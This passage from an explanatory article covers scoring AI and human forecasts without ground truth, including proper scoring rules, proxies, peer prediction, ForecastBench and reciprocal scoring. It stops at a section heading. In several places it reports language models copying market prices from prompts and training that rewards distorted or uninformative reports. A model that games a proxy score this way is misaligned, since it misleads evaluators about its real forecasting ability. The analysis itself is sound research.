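# Scoring AI Forecasts and Reports Without Ground Truth

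## Scoring a probability with and without the outcome

A probabilistic forecast assigns an event a probability between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. A scoring rule is a formula for grading such a forecast against what later happened. Meteorologists introduced scoring rules to judge weather forecasts, and economists use them to pay people for stating what they believe. More recently, AI developers have used them as the reward when training language models to forecast.

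All these uses require the ground truth, meaning the event's outcome or the correct answer. Often nobody has it, because the event may be decades away or checking the answer may take more money or effort than the answer is worth. Researchers have therefore proposed scoring reports with proxies for the ground truth: other people's forecasts, an error-prone grader, another model's answer, or the forecaster's own answers to related questions. How well a proxy works depends on which report earns the best score under it. When the outcome is known, it is clear which report scores best.

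### Why honesty wins when the outcome arrives

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. A scoring rule assigns a loss that depends on q and on the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rule is proper if reporting q = p minimizes the expected loss, calculated using the forecaster's belief p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. John McCarthy stated the definition clearly in 1956.

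Brier's rule charges the squared gap between report and outcome, (q − y)². The logarithmic rule charges −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, so the loss depends on how much probability the forecast gave to the thing that occurred. Averaging the Brier loss over the two outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's belief, gives

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No report can change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The forecaster controls only (q − p)², and that is zero when the report equals the belief and positive everywhere else. For a belief of 0.7 the numbers are these:

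| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The last column shows absolute error, |q − y|, as a cautionary example of a sensible-looking measure that is not proper. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 minimizes their expected error by reporting 1.

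The same report is best under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, but they penalize bad reports differently. The penalty for a confident mistake is at most 1 under the Brier rule and has no upper limit under the logarithmic rule, so people who train models with the logarithmic rule usually confine reports to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. "The better forecaster" therefore always means better under a chosen rule, even when forecasts are scored against actual outcomes rather than a proxy.

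### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many forecasts. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by probability into bins (typically ten) and averages the gap between each bin's average forecast and the share of its events that happened, weighting each bin by its size.

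Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 0.3 is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier loss of 0.21. A second forecaster, who can tell wetter days from drier ones, says 0.6 on 40% of days and 0.1 on the rest. If it rains on 60% and 10% of those days respectively, this forecaster is also calibrated, with an average loss of only 0.15. If the second forecaster becomes overconfident and says 0.8 on the wetter days, when the true chance is still 0.6, the forecasts are no longer calibrated. But the average loss rises only to about 0.17, still well below the first forecaster's 0.21.

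Statisticians split the average loss into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how far the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as sharp forecasts subject to calibration. A proxy can damage either calibration or discrimination, and a low calibration error does not show that discrimination is intact.

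### Why the outcome may be missing

The reporter is whoever or whatever gives the answer. It may be an AI forecaster answering a question about 2045, or an AI system answering questions about what it knows when its evaluator cannot see the same evidence. It may also be a person judging whether an AI's long, technical answer is correct.

The reasons for a missing outcome also vary. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can verify, and sorted the problems by who can observe the truth and when. A long-range forecast resolves after the people who wanted it have died. A policy adviser's claim about an option the government rejected never resolves, because its outcome is counterfactual. Participants in a drug trial know whether they drank alcohol, but the experimenters do not. In other cases the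 outcome is observed but makes the reward worthless. An employee whose firm will pay for a forecast of its own bankruptcy only after the quarter ends should report a probability of zero, because the firm could not pay if it went bankrupt. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, add outcomes that depend on the report, as when a member of an admissions committee predicts that a candidate will be rejected and can use a veto to make the prediction true.

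The cost of checking outcomes is a limited obstacle because a proper score can work even if only some outcomes are checked. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant leaves it proper, so a reporter who faces any real chance of a check still does best by being honest. Lehmann gives the example of ten studies, at least one of which may face replication. Lehmann also argues firmly that schemes without ground truth should give way whenever the truth is available. Under a proper score, a reporter who cares only about the expected reward should be honest whatever others do. When a scheme compares reports with each other, the reward depends on what others say, and reporters may be able to collude to raise it.

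### Scoring against a reference

Let R be any number that takes the place of the outcome in the Brier rule: a grader's verdict, the average of other forecasts, another model's answer coded as 0 or 1. Let m be the value the reporter expects R to take, given everything it knows. The expected loss from reporting q is then

E[(q − R)²] = Var(R) + (q − m)²

To prove this, write q − R as (q − m) − (R − m) and square it. The cross term vanishes because R − m averages to zero. The earlier formula is the special case in which R is the outcome, so m = p and Var(R) = p(1 − p). The reporter must not be able to influence R through its own report, a condition that will be very important later.

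The best report is therefore m, whatever the reporter believes about the event. Reporting m instead of a believed probability p raises the reporter's expected Brier loss against the real outcome by (m − p)². A reporter who believes 0.7 and expects the reference to average 0.6 will report 0.6, which raises that loss by 0.01. If the expected reference were 0.4, the increase would be 0.09. When m equals p, honest reporting is optimal however noisy the reference is. The logarithmic rule leads to the same best report, provided R lies between 0 and 1, but the same gap adds a different amount of loss.

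This gap between the best-scoring report and the reporter's belief, m − p, is the report bias. Incentives cause it, and it disappears if the reporter ignores the score. Ranking error, in which a worse forecaster scores better, can occur even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the reference averages 0.5. Of two honest forecasters, a perfectly informed one reports 0.7 and a poorly informed one reports 0.55. The informed forecaster's expected loss is lower by 0.0225 when scored against the outcome, but higher by 0.0375 when scored against the reference. Anyone who used the scores against the reference to decide which forecaster to trust, or which model to release, would pick the wrong one.

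Added noise remains, and an evaluator has to average out this extra random variation over more questions. Real outcomes are already noisy, with a variance of 0.21 at p = 0.7. The average of many forecasts may well vary less than that, but a grader's verdict can vary much more once it is rescaled to cancel the grader's known errors. Halving the random error in an average score takes four times as many questions.

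### Paying raters to predict each other

The oldest family of proxies uses a second person's report. The simplest version, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match. This can reward a player for giving a less specific answer than they know. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognizes the species in a photograph of an Iberian lynx, but doubts that their partner will, should type "lynx".

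Miller and colleagues give a numerical example in which paying raters to agree rewards dishonesty, and they propose a fix. Two raters try a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives a good experience 85% of the time and a low-quality one 45% of the time, so 65% of experiences are good. A rater who has just had a bad experience lowers her opinion of the product, but the other rater's experience is still more likely to have been good than bad, by 54% to 46%. If she is paid for agreement, she therefore expects to earn more by reporting a good experience. Two people grading the same AI answer have the same incentive to misreport when most answers are fine and one grader spots a flaw.

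They called their repair the peer-prediction method. A central office translates each report into a forecast of the other rater's report. "Good" becomes a 71% chance that the other rater also says "good", and "bad" becomes a 54% chance. The office then scores that forecast with a proper rule. Under the logarithmic rule (signed so that higher is better), a rater who had a bad experience expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. In terms of the identity, the reference is the other rater's report, which has an expected value of 0.54 after a bad experience, and the office translates the honest report into exactly that number. The name peer prediction now covers any mechanism that scores a report by its statistical relation to other reports.

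The result depends on the other rater's honesty. Suppose instead that the other rater says "good" every time without trying the product. Answering "good" now scores −0.34 and answering "bad" scores −0.62, so the best reply is to always say "good" too. This is an equilibrium, because neither rater gains by changing alone, but it is uninformative, because the reports have nothing to do with the product. In this example it also gives both raters a higher score than honesty, which averages about −0.63 each. Always saying "bad" is an equilibrium too, with a lower score of −0.77.

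No scheme that only compares reports can eliminate uninformative equilibria. If nobody else's report depends on the question, looking at the question cannot help anyone predict those reports. Designers can try to make these equilibria less rewarding than honesty, and much of the later literature does so. Lehmann judged the experimental evidence on whether such incentives work on people to be sparse and weak, and largely blamed complexity, since respondents who cannot see how a report turns into a reward have no reason to respond to the incentive.

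### Paying a person and training a model

A language model doesn't need the rule explained to it. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model produce several answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. This removes Lehmann's obstacle but introduces another. An incentive theorem identifies the report with the best expected score, but it doesn't establish whether a particular training procedure will lead the model to that report.

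Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that training can easily produce poorly calibrated probabilities even when the outcomes are real and the score is strictly proper. They studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Their toy model had to learn the success rates of 20 categories from 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes, with the logarithmic score as its reward. Under standard GRPO, it reported the lowest permitted probability for every category with a rate below one half and the highest for every category above. The expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division by the standard deviation. Qwen3-4B, a language model trained to predict the results of gene-editing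 experiments, showed the same pattern, with errors of 0.292 and 0.036. The share of predictions on the right side of one half hardly differed, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the problem.

When the model's reports cluster above one half, the rewards within a group differ much more if the event fails to happen than if it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards therefore shrinks the training update from failures more than the update from successes. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting target for each outcome, which is its probability divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the targets sum to one. For a true probability of 0.7 and large groups of reports clustered closely around it, the formula gives a target of about 0.84. Once the reports have moved to 0.84, the target is above 0.92,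 and it keeps rising as the reports follow it. The Brier rule gives the same figures as the logarithmic one. This upward drift is in effect a report bias that the training procedure creates without any proxy.

Strictly proper scoring rules can also produce different forecasters, even though the same theorem applies to all of them. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with five such rules on 7,076 resolved news questions. They left out the troublesome division and held the data and training steps fixed. On 965 test questions, the untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.186, while the five trained versions ranged from 0.165 to 0.173. The trained versions' calibration errors ranged from 0.043 to 0.095. Most of the comparison rests on a single training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be luck,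 but luck is a less likely explanation for the spread in calibration.

Training with peer prediction may also settle on an equilibrium that isn't truthful. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, proved that "no regret", a standard guarantee that a learner does about as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy, does not ensure that learners end up reporting truthfully. They also proved that in one popular mechanism, learners that update only on their cumulative rewards do converge to truthful reporting if they meet one further condition. Anyone applying this result to a large language model trained with GRPO would have to defend the assumption that the model resembles those learners. In the product-rating example, a pair of models that happened to learn to always say "good" would earn more than an honest pair, and training would give them no incentive to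 return to honest reports.

### What training on real outcomes achieves

A proxy has to work nearly as well for developers as scoring against the true outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of what true outcomes provide on yes-or-no questions. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date, generated questions about what would happen next, and let the model, Qwen3-32B, see only articles from before the cutoff. The training set had 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model produced four forecasts for each question, and the reward for each forecast was its logarithmic score minus the average score of the four. All test questions had forecast dates from February 2025 onward.

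On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the Brier loss from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The initial loss was only slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 to every question. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the loss only to 0.239, and an untrained model with seven times as many parameters reached 0.211, so neither repetition nor size accounts for the gain. On 500 held-out generated questions, training lowered the loss from 0.243 to 0.198.

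Even this "ground truth" came from a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read later news and decided what had happened. The researchers discarded questions it could not settle with high confidence. Because it never saw the forecasts, its mistakes could not favour the model being trained, though they could still add noise and some bias.

Later work let the model look for its own evidence. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecasts at several dates before each event resolved, for a total of 3,965 training tasks. Their Brier loss sums the squared gaps over every possible answer, which makes it twice the usual figure on a yes-or-no question, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those above. The loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. When they gave the trained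 and untrained models identical sets of articles, the trained model's loss was still about 0.06 lower, whereas switching to the articles that the trained model had found lowered it by only 0.011 to 0.016. The model had therefore mostly learned how to turn evidence into a probability. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration gain of 30–40% from a similar design with over 2,100 Polymarket questions. Its small model also scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, 0.254 against 0.256, but the difference is too small to mean much.

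In the Metaculus result, training on outcomes lowered the Brier loss by 0.068. By the (m − p)² formula, a proxy that shifted every report by 0.26 from the probability the evidence supports would raise the loss by the same amount and cancel the gain. A shift of 0.1 would raise it by 0.01, about a seventh of the gain.

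## Scoring forecasts against the average of other forecasts

An evaluator who has several forecasts of the same event and can't wait for the outcome can use their average as a reference. The average tends to be more accurate than the individual forecasts. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) works out when scoring against such a reference encourages forecasters to report honestly, and tests whether it identifies the good forecasters. One example is whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030, since few forecasters would wait that long for payment. Another is the US presidential race in the fifty states. Voting closes on the same day everywhere, so no state's result comes in time to show whose forecasts for the other states deserve more weight.

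### A proxy that is right on average

The quadratic proxy scoring rule puts a proxy R, a number from 0 to 1, where the Brier rule has the outcome. Written as a loss, it is

(q − R)²

Witkowski and colleagues proved that the rule is strictly proper exactly when

E[R | p] = p for every p from 0 to 1

where p is the true probability of the event. They call a proxy with this property unbiased. This follows from the identity for scoring against a reference, since the best report is the value that the reporter expects R to take. Wherever that value differs from p, some dishonest report does better.

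The proxy can meet this condition without being close to p on any single question. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the proxy is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances. The proxy misses by 0.2 every time, but a forecaster who cannot tell which way it will miss expects it to average 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.04, against 0.08 for reporting 0.5 or 0.9. The real outcome also averages 0.7 without ever equaling it, because it is 1 on 70% of such occasions and 0 on the rest. Witkowski and colleagues can therefore treat ordinary proper scoring as a special case of their rule. The outcome is the noisier of these two proxies, with a variance of 0.21 against 0.04.

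A more general version of the theorem covers features of the proxy other than its average. For example, absolute error, which rewards exaggeration when forecasts are scored against the outcome, becomes proper when they are scored against a proxy whose median equals the true probability.

The condition has to hold at each probability separately. A proxy that is too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones can have zero average error across a set of questions, but forecasters would still gain by shifting their reports toward the middle. The theorem also assumes that the forecaster does not know the proxy's value in advance, because a forecaster who can look it up does best by copying it.

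### Extremizing the mean

The plain average of a group's forecasts tends to be too cautious to serve as an unbiased proxy. Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. Two people each flip it once in private, then forecast the chance of heads on a public flip. Someone who saw heads should say 0.68. If both saw heads, the average is also 0.68, but two heads are stronger evidence than one, so the right forecast is about 0.76.

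To correct for this they used the extremized mean, which pushes the average forecast y away from one half:

y^a / (y^a + (1 − y)^a)

The formula leaves the average unchanged when a = 1 and squares the odds when a = 2, the value that had worked best in earlier seasons of the tournament. In the coin example, the right value is about 1.56. If both people had watched the same flip, their agreement would add nothing and the right value would be 1. The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which an evaluator may not know. Several copies of one language model reading the same articles would be close to two people watching the same flip.

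Too much extremizing creates a report bias. A mean of 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3, and squaring them gives 49 to 9, a probability of about 0.845. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecaster who knows this scores best by reporting 0.845. The exaggeration raises the expected Brier loss against the real outcome by about 0.021, almost a third of the 0.068 improvement that training on outcomes produced on the Metaculus questions.

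Witkowski and colleagues accept that any proxy built from forecasts will be slightly biased, but suggest that forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it. This defence is reasonable for people in a tournament but weaker for a language model in reinforcement learning, because training makes high-scoring reports more likely whether or not the model could explain why they score well.

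The bias also compounds when the same forecasters supply the proxy and respond to the score. Suppose everyone starts at 0.7 and then moves to the best-scoring report, 0.845. The mean is now 0.845, the proxy rises to 0.967, and the next adjustment moves reports closer to 1. If the proxy is the plain mean, the group can settle on any forecast. For example, if everyone reports 0.5 on every question, everyone has a loss of zero and nobody gains by changing. This is the same uninformative equilibrium found in peer prediction, and Witkowski and colleagues describe the evidence on whether it causes problems in practice as mixed.

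### The Good Judgment test

Witkowski and colleagues' experiment concerned the other use of a score, deciding which of two forecasters is better. The Good Judgment Project supplied the US intelligence community with forecasts of geopolitical events, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election. Witkowski and colleagues used forecasts from the project's third year, which started in August 2013. For each question, they averaged the forecasts each person made in the first week. This gave 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions.

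The study used 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, it drew 30 questions at random and used the real outcomes to determine which forecaster had the lower Brier loss. It then drew between one and 30 other questions and tested two ways of predicting that winner, one using Brier losses on real outcomes and the other using squared distances to the extremized mean. It repeated the draws 100 times for each pair and each number of questions.

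With up to four questions, scoring against the proxy predicted the winner slightly more often than scoring against the outcomes. A single outcome favours whichever forecaster was closer to the extreme that occurred, while the proxy usually lies between the extremes and adds less noise. With more questions, scoring against the outcomes was more accurate. At 30 questions it predicted the winner 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the proxy.

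The outcomes of 30 questions don't always identify the better forecaster. If a set of 30 does so with probability c, two such sets agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². An agreement rate of 0.71 implies that c is 0.82, and similar reasoning gives 0.73 for the proxy. Witkowski and colleagues describe this as about 89% of what the outcomes achieve, but that overstates the proxy's performance because a coin toss would be right half the time. The proxy's improvement over 0.5 is about 72% of the outcomes' improvement. More questions would probably not eliminate the difference, because the proxy's success rate seemed to be levelling off at a lower value, as expected if the extremized mean is biased.

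The proxy did better at ranking people on the questions it had scored. Proxy scores on 30 questions predicted who would be more accurate on those questions 71% of the time, as often as real outcomes from 30 other questions did. Someone who wants to give better forecasters more weight on unresolved questions may therefore lose very little by using the proxy.

These results are evidence about using proxy scores to evaluate forecasters. The tournament had scored its forecasters against real outcomes, and Witkowski and colleagues calculated the proxy scores afterwards, so the forecasters had no reason to aim at the crowd's average. Witkowski and colleagues left it to later experiments to test how the proxy affects people who know it determines their reward.

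### Closeness to the crowd as a sign of skill

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho's *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* uses a slightly different proxy, the expected Brier score. It averages the Brier losses a forecaster would receive under each possible outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. In the paper's example, a doctoral student gives a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of the year, and the crowd says 25%. The student's expected loss is 0.1975. Of this, 0.1875 comes from the crowd's uncertainty and is the same for every forecaster, and the remaining 0.01 is the squared distance between 0.15 and 0.25. The expected Brier score and the squared distance therefore rank forecasters identically when everyone is scored on the same questions against the same crowd forecasts.

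In their study, 175 people completed five rounds of forecasts, about three weeks apart, on topics such as the 2020 US election, COVID-19 cases and the price of Bitcoin. Proxy scores correlated with real Brier losses at 0.56 for single forecasts and 0.66 for each person's average over the whole study. Himmelstein and colleagues also split 11 of the questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Proxy scores on one group predicted real losses on the other almost as well as real losses on the first group did. As in the Good Judgment data, participants earned bonuses for real accuracy and had no reason to try to match the crowd's forecasts.

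A single forecaster chosen by proxy score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The same person ranked first in every round, which could have been luck, so the researchers also drew forecasters at random from the top 50. The advantage remained, mostly because people who made large errors had been excluded. The proxy separated poor forecasters from the rest better than it separated good from very good ones. Selecting people by proxy score did not make the crowd's average more accurate.

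*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviewed more than 40 ways of identifying skilled forecasters and sorted them into five categories, roughly in order of how closely they track skill. Measures of agreement with other forecasters came second, below measures that use real outcomes and above forecasting habits, psychological tests and professional expertise.

### Why beating the crowd costs points

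Scoring forecasts against the crowd's average works as a filter because a forecast far from that of a sensible crowd is usually wrong. But forecasters who match the crowd exactly get the lowest loss, so anyone who uses information the crowd lacks to make a different forecast gets a higher one. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the crowd says 0.5, a forecaster who says 0.8 gets a higher loss than one who says 0.5.

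| Report | Expected Brier loss against the outcome | Loss against the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 (copies the crowd) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 (badly wrong) | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The correct forecaster beats the copier by 0.09 when scored against the outcome, but loses by the same amount when scored against the crowd. The two margins are always equal because both are (p − c)², where p is the true probability and c is the crowd's forecast. Scoring against the crowd also gives the correct forecaster and the badly wrong one the same loss, because it measures only distance from the crowd and they are equally far from it.

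This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes an unbiased proxy. Such a proxy would sometimes be above 0.8 and sometimes below it, and the forecaster could not tell which. Here the crowd lacks the evidence that supports 0.8, so the well-informed forecaster knows that the crowd's average will be too low. The forecaster therefore scores best by reporting a prediction of that average, which is the explicit task in reciprocal scoring.

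### Crowd forecasts and market prices in AI benchmarks

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that gives AI systems a new set of questions every two weeks. Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others were generated from datasets such as economic statistics. The benchmark was designed to score each forecast on an unresolved market question by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the previous day, then switch to the real outcome once the question resolved. It scored dataset questions, whose horizons ran from a week to ten years, only against real outcomes as their dates came up.

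Forecasts were scored against the latest crowd forecast, so the penalty for being more accurate than the crowd could shrink over time. If the crowd in the table learned what the correct forecaster already knew, its forecast would rise from 0.5 toward 0.8. Once it passed 0.65, the correct forecaster would score better than someone who had copied the original 0.5. This might happen quickly for an event next month, but the better forecaster might score worse for years if the event is in 2030.

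*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with web search could match the crowd forecasts that ForecastBench uses as its standard on unresolved questions by retrieving the latest one. Copying was common when the benchmark supplied the market price. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, and that 26 of 122 were identical to them. Market prices are accurate enough that copying them also scores well against real outcomes, but a good score earned this way reveals little about the model's own ability.

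Paleka and colleagues proposed measuring a system's edge over the crowd instead. ForecastBench's main leaderboard now does this for market questions, by subtracting the price's own Brier loss from the forecaster's:

(q − y)² − (c − y)²

Here y is the outcome and c is the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Copying that price scores zero. A forecaster who reports the true probability has an expected score of −(p − c)², so disagreeing with the price now improves the expected score by as much as it worsened it under the proxy. Because the price is now a baseline and not a substitute for the outcome, the score can't be computed until the question resolves. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, could reproduce the published market score of the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, from the 57 of their market questions that had resolved. According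 to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but some skew toward short horizons is unavoidable when only resolved questions count.

By August 2026, 442 of the 527 entries that Dominus tested had done significantly worse than the price, and none had done clearly better after allowing for the number of comparisons. The price had an advantage because the forecasters saw only a price from ten days earlier, which had a Brier loss of 0.084 instead of 0.077. The superforecasters' median forecast, with a score of −0.017, and a system from the company Cassi AI, with −0.022, still came close to beating the price. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters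 on ForecastBench* had reported in July that Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. If a forecaster who always reported true probabilities had the same margin over the price as Cassi's system, scoring them against that price would make them appear 0.022 worse than someone who copied it.

ForecastBench also ran its own test models with and without the market price in the prompt. Dominus gives the results on the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier loss). Converted back to Brier loss, the typical adjusted loss was about 0.235 without the price, barely better than always answering 0.5. With the price it fell to about 0.102, slightly worse than the 0.085 the models would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

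Other benchmarks avoid the proxy by using questions that have resolved or soon will, so they can't score a forecast about 2045. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes a test with 1,907 resolved questions, in which the AI can search only a frozen snapshot of the internet. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) introduces Polymarket-Sim, which selects 30 questions each day that should resolve the next day. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays old prediction markets and compares each forecast with both the outcome and the market price at the time, so readers can see whether a disagreement with the market was justified.

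### Training on prices

The case for using prices as training targets is stronger. A price that typically differs from a true probability of 0.7 by 0.05 has a variance of only 0.0025, compared with 0.21 for the outcome, and it is available immediately. Training on many questions averages out pricing errors that a model cannot predict from what it reads, but the model will learn any errors it can predict. Xu and colleagues name liquidity, herding and participants' mistakes as possible sources of error.

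Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket. Each model read a short summary of the news and gave a probability. Its loss was the expected logarithmic loss, taking the market price as the probability of "yes". Training cut this loss from 1.66 to 0.42 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 0.98 to 0.31 for one with 3 billion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, had a loss of 0.62. Four of the 512 summaries revealed the price or something close to it, but Levy calculates that this could account for at most 0.039 of the difference in loss between any two models.

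These losses measure how close a forecast is to the market price. The small models learned to reproduce the market's forecasts better than Claude did, but this means they forecast better only to the extent that the market was right. Where Claude's forecast was more accurate than the market's, its distance from the price still increased its loss.

Levy's argument for preferring prices to outcomes rests largely on a simulation with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one model for getting close to the correct number, which is like scoring a forecast against the true probability. For a second model, Levy randomly replaced the correct number with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 60 became 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. A third model earned rewards only for correct formatting. After 512 examples, the first model gave the right answer about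 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The second averaged about 65% over several runs, so at this scale random outcomes were worse feedback than no feedback on the answers. When Levy trained models on real resolved questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything.

The simulation is reasonable evidence that noisy targets slow learning, but weak evidence against training on outcomes. Levy ran these experiments with the standard form of GRPO, before Bereket and Leskovec showed that its division by the standard deviation distorts probabilities. In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledged that this weakens the outcome-based results. Turtel and colleagues, who left out the division and had 5,120 questions, obtained large gains from outcomes alone. A fair test would train one copy of a model on the prices and another on the outcomes of the same questions, then compare the two on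 later events.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it is hard for a model trained only on market predictions to surpass the market, and suggests combining prices with outcomes. If a squared loss gives weight w to the price and 1 − w to the outcome, the best report is wc + (1 − w)p. With equal weights, the forecaster in the table would report 0.65 instead of 0.5. That reduces the extra Brier loss from 0.09 to 0.0225, but half of the training signal is again unavailable until the outcome is known.

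## Asking forecasters to predict other forecasters: reciprocal scoring

Some questions never get an outcome or a market price. In the summer of 2020, a US official might have asked how many lives a national mask mandate would save. The official could request two forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, one assuming a mandate takes effect and one assuming it doesn't. But governments tend to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster who thinks mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

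In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters how many people would die if the government imposed a policy immediately and nothing else changed. No later count of deaths can answer that question, because the government did not impose the policy immediately. They therefore scored each answer against the answers of other skilled forecasters.

### How the score works

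The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person submits a forecast q and tries to match M, the median forecast of the other team. The loss is

(q − M)²

and a lower average loss earns a larger prize. The organizers use the median because a few wild forecasts hardly affect it, and they can calculate every score as soon as both teams have finished.

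Unlike the participants in the studies by Witkowski and Himmelstein, these forecasters know that their reward depends on what other people say. Each forecaster's best report is therefore the value they expect M to take.

### Why forecasters might agree on the truth

People who must match each other's answers without communicating look for the answer that everyone expects everyone else to choose, which game theorists call a Schelling point. The hope behind reciprocal scoring, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* sums it up, is that if forecasters expect each other to try to be accurate, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer.

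Karger and colleagues illustrate the argument with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Someone who does no work says zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. If all three give any one of these numbers, nobody gains by changing alone, so there are two lazy equilibria as well as the diligent one. Four premises remove the lazy ones:

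1. Anna always does the serious modelling.
2. Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three will do it.
3. The prize is large enough to justify the work.
4. Everyone believes that careful work leads to the same answer.

Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves. This argument shows that their forecasts will agree. To conclude that the forecasts will also be accurate, we have to assume that careful work leads to the right answer, and the organizers base that assumption on the forecasters' track records.

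The example also depends on a prize that requires all three to match. With the median rule that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice, one diligent forecaster is not enough. If eleven members of a twelve-person team say zero and Anna says 500 million, the team's median is still zero, so the other team's best reply is also zero. Forecasters need to believe that most of the other team will forecast diligently.

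In the formal version of the argument, each forecaster receives a private signal about the true number, with an independent random error. She cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others' average, with weight π. Her best report is

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster knows nothing about the number beyond her own signal. That signal is then her best estimate of both quantities, so she reports it honestly.

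Real forecasters share much public information, and this changes the result. Suppose everyone also knows a public estimate that is as reliable as one private signal. The most accurate report gives each a weight of one half. But if matching counts as much as being right, the equilibrium weight on the private signal falls to one third. If matching counts nine times as much, the weight falls to about 9%. It approaches zero as forecasters stop caring about being right. They put more weight on the public estimate because it helps them predict both the truth and each other. Karger and colleagues cite a related 2014 paper by Waggoner and Chen, which showed that paying two people according to how close their answers are elicits their common knowledge.

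### Evidence the other team lacks

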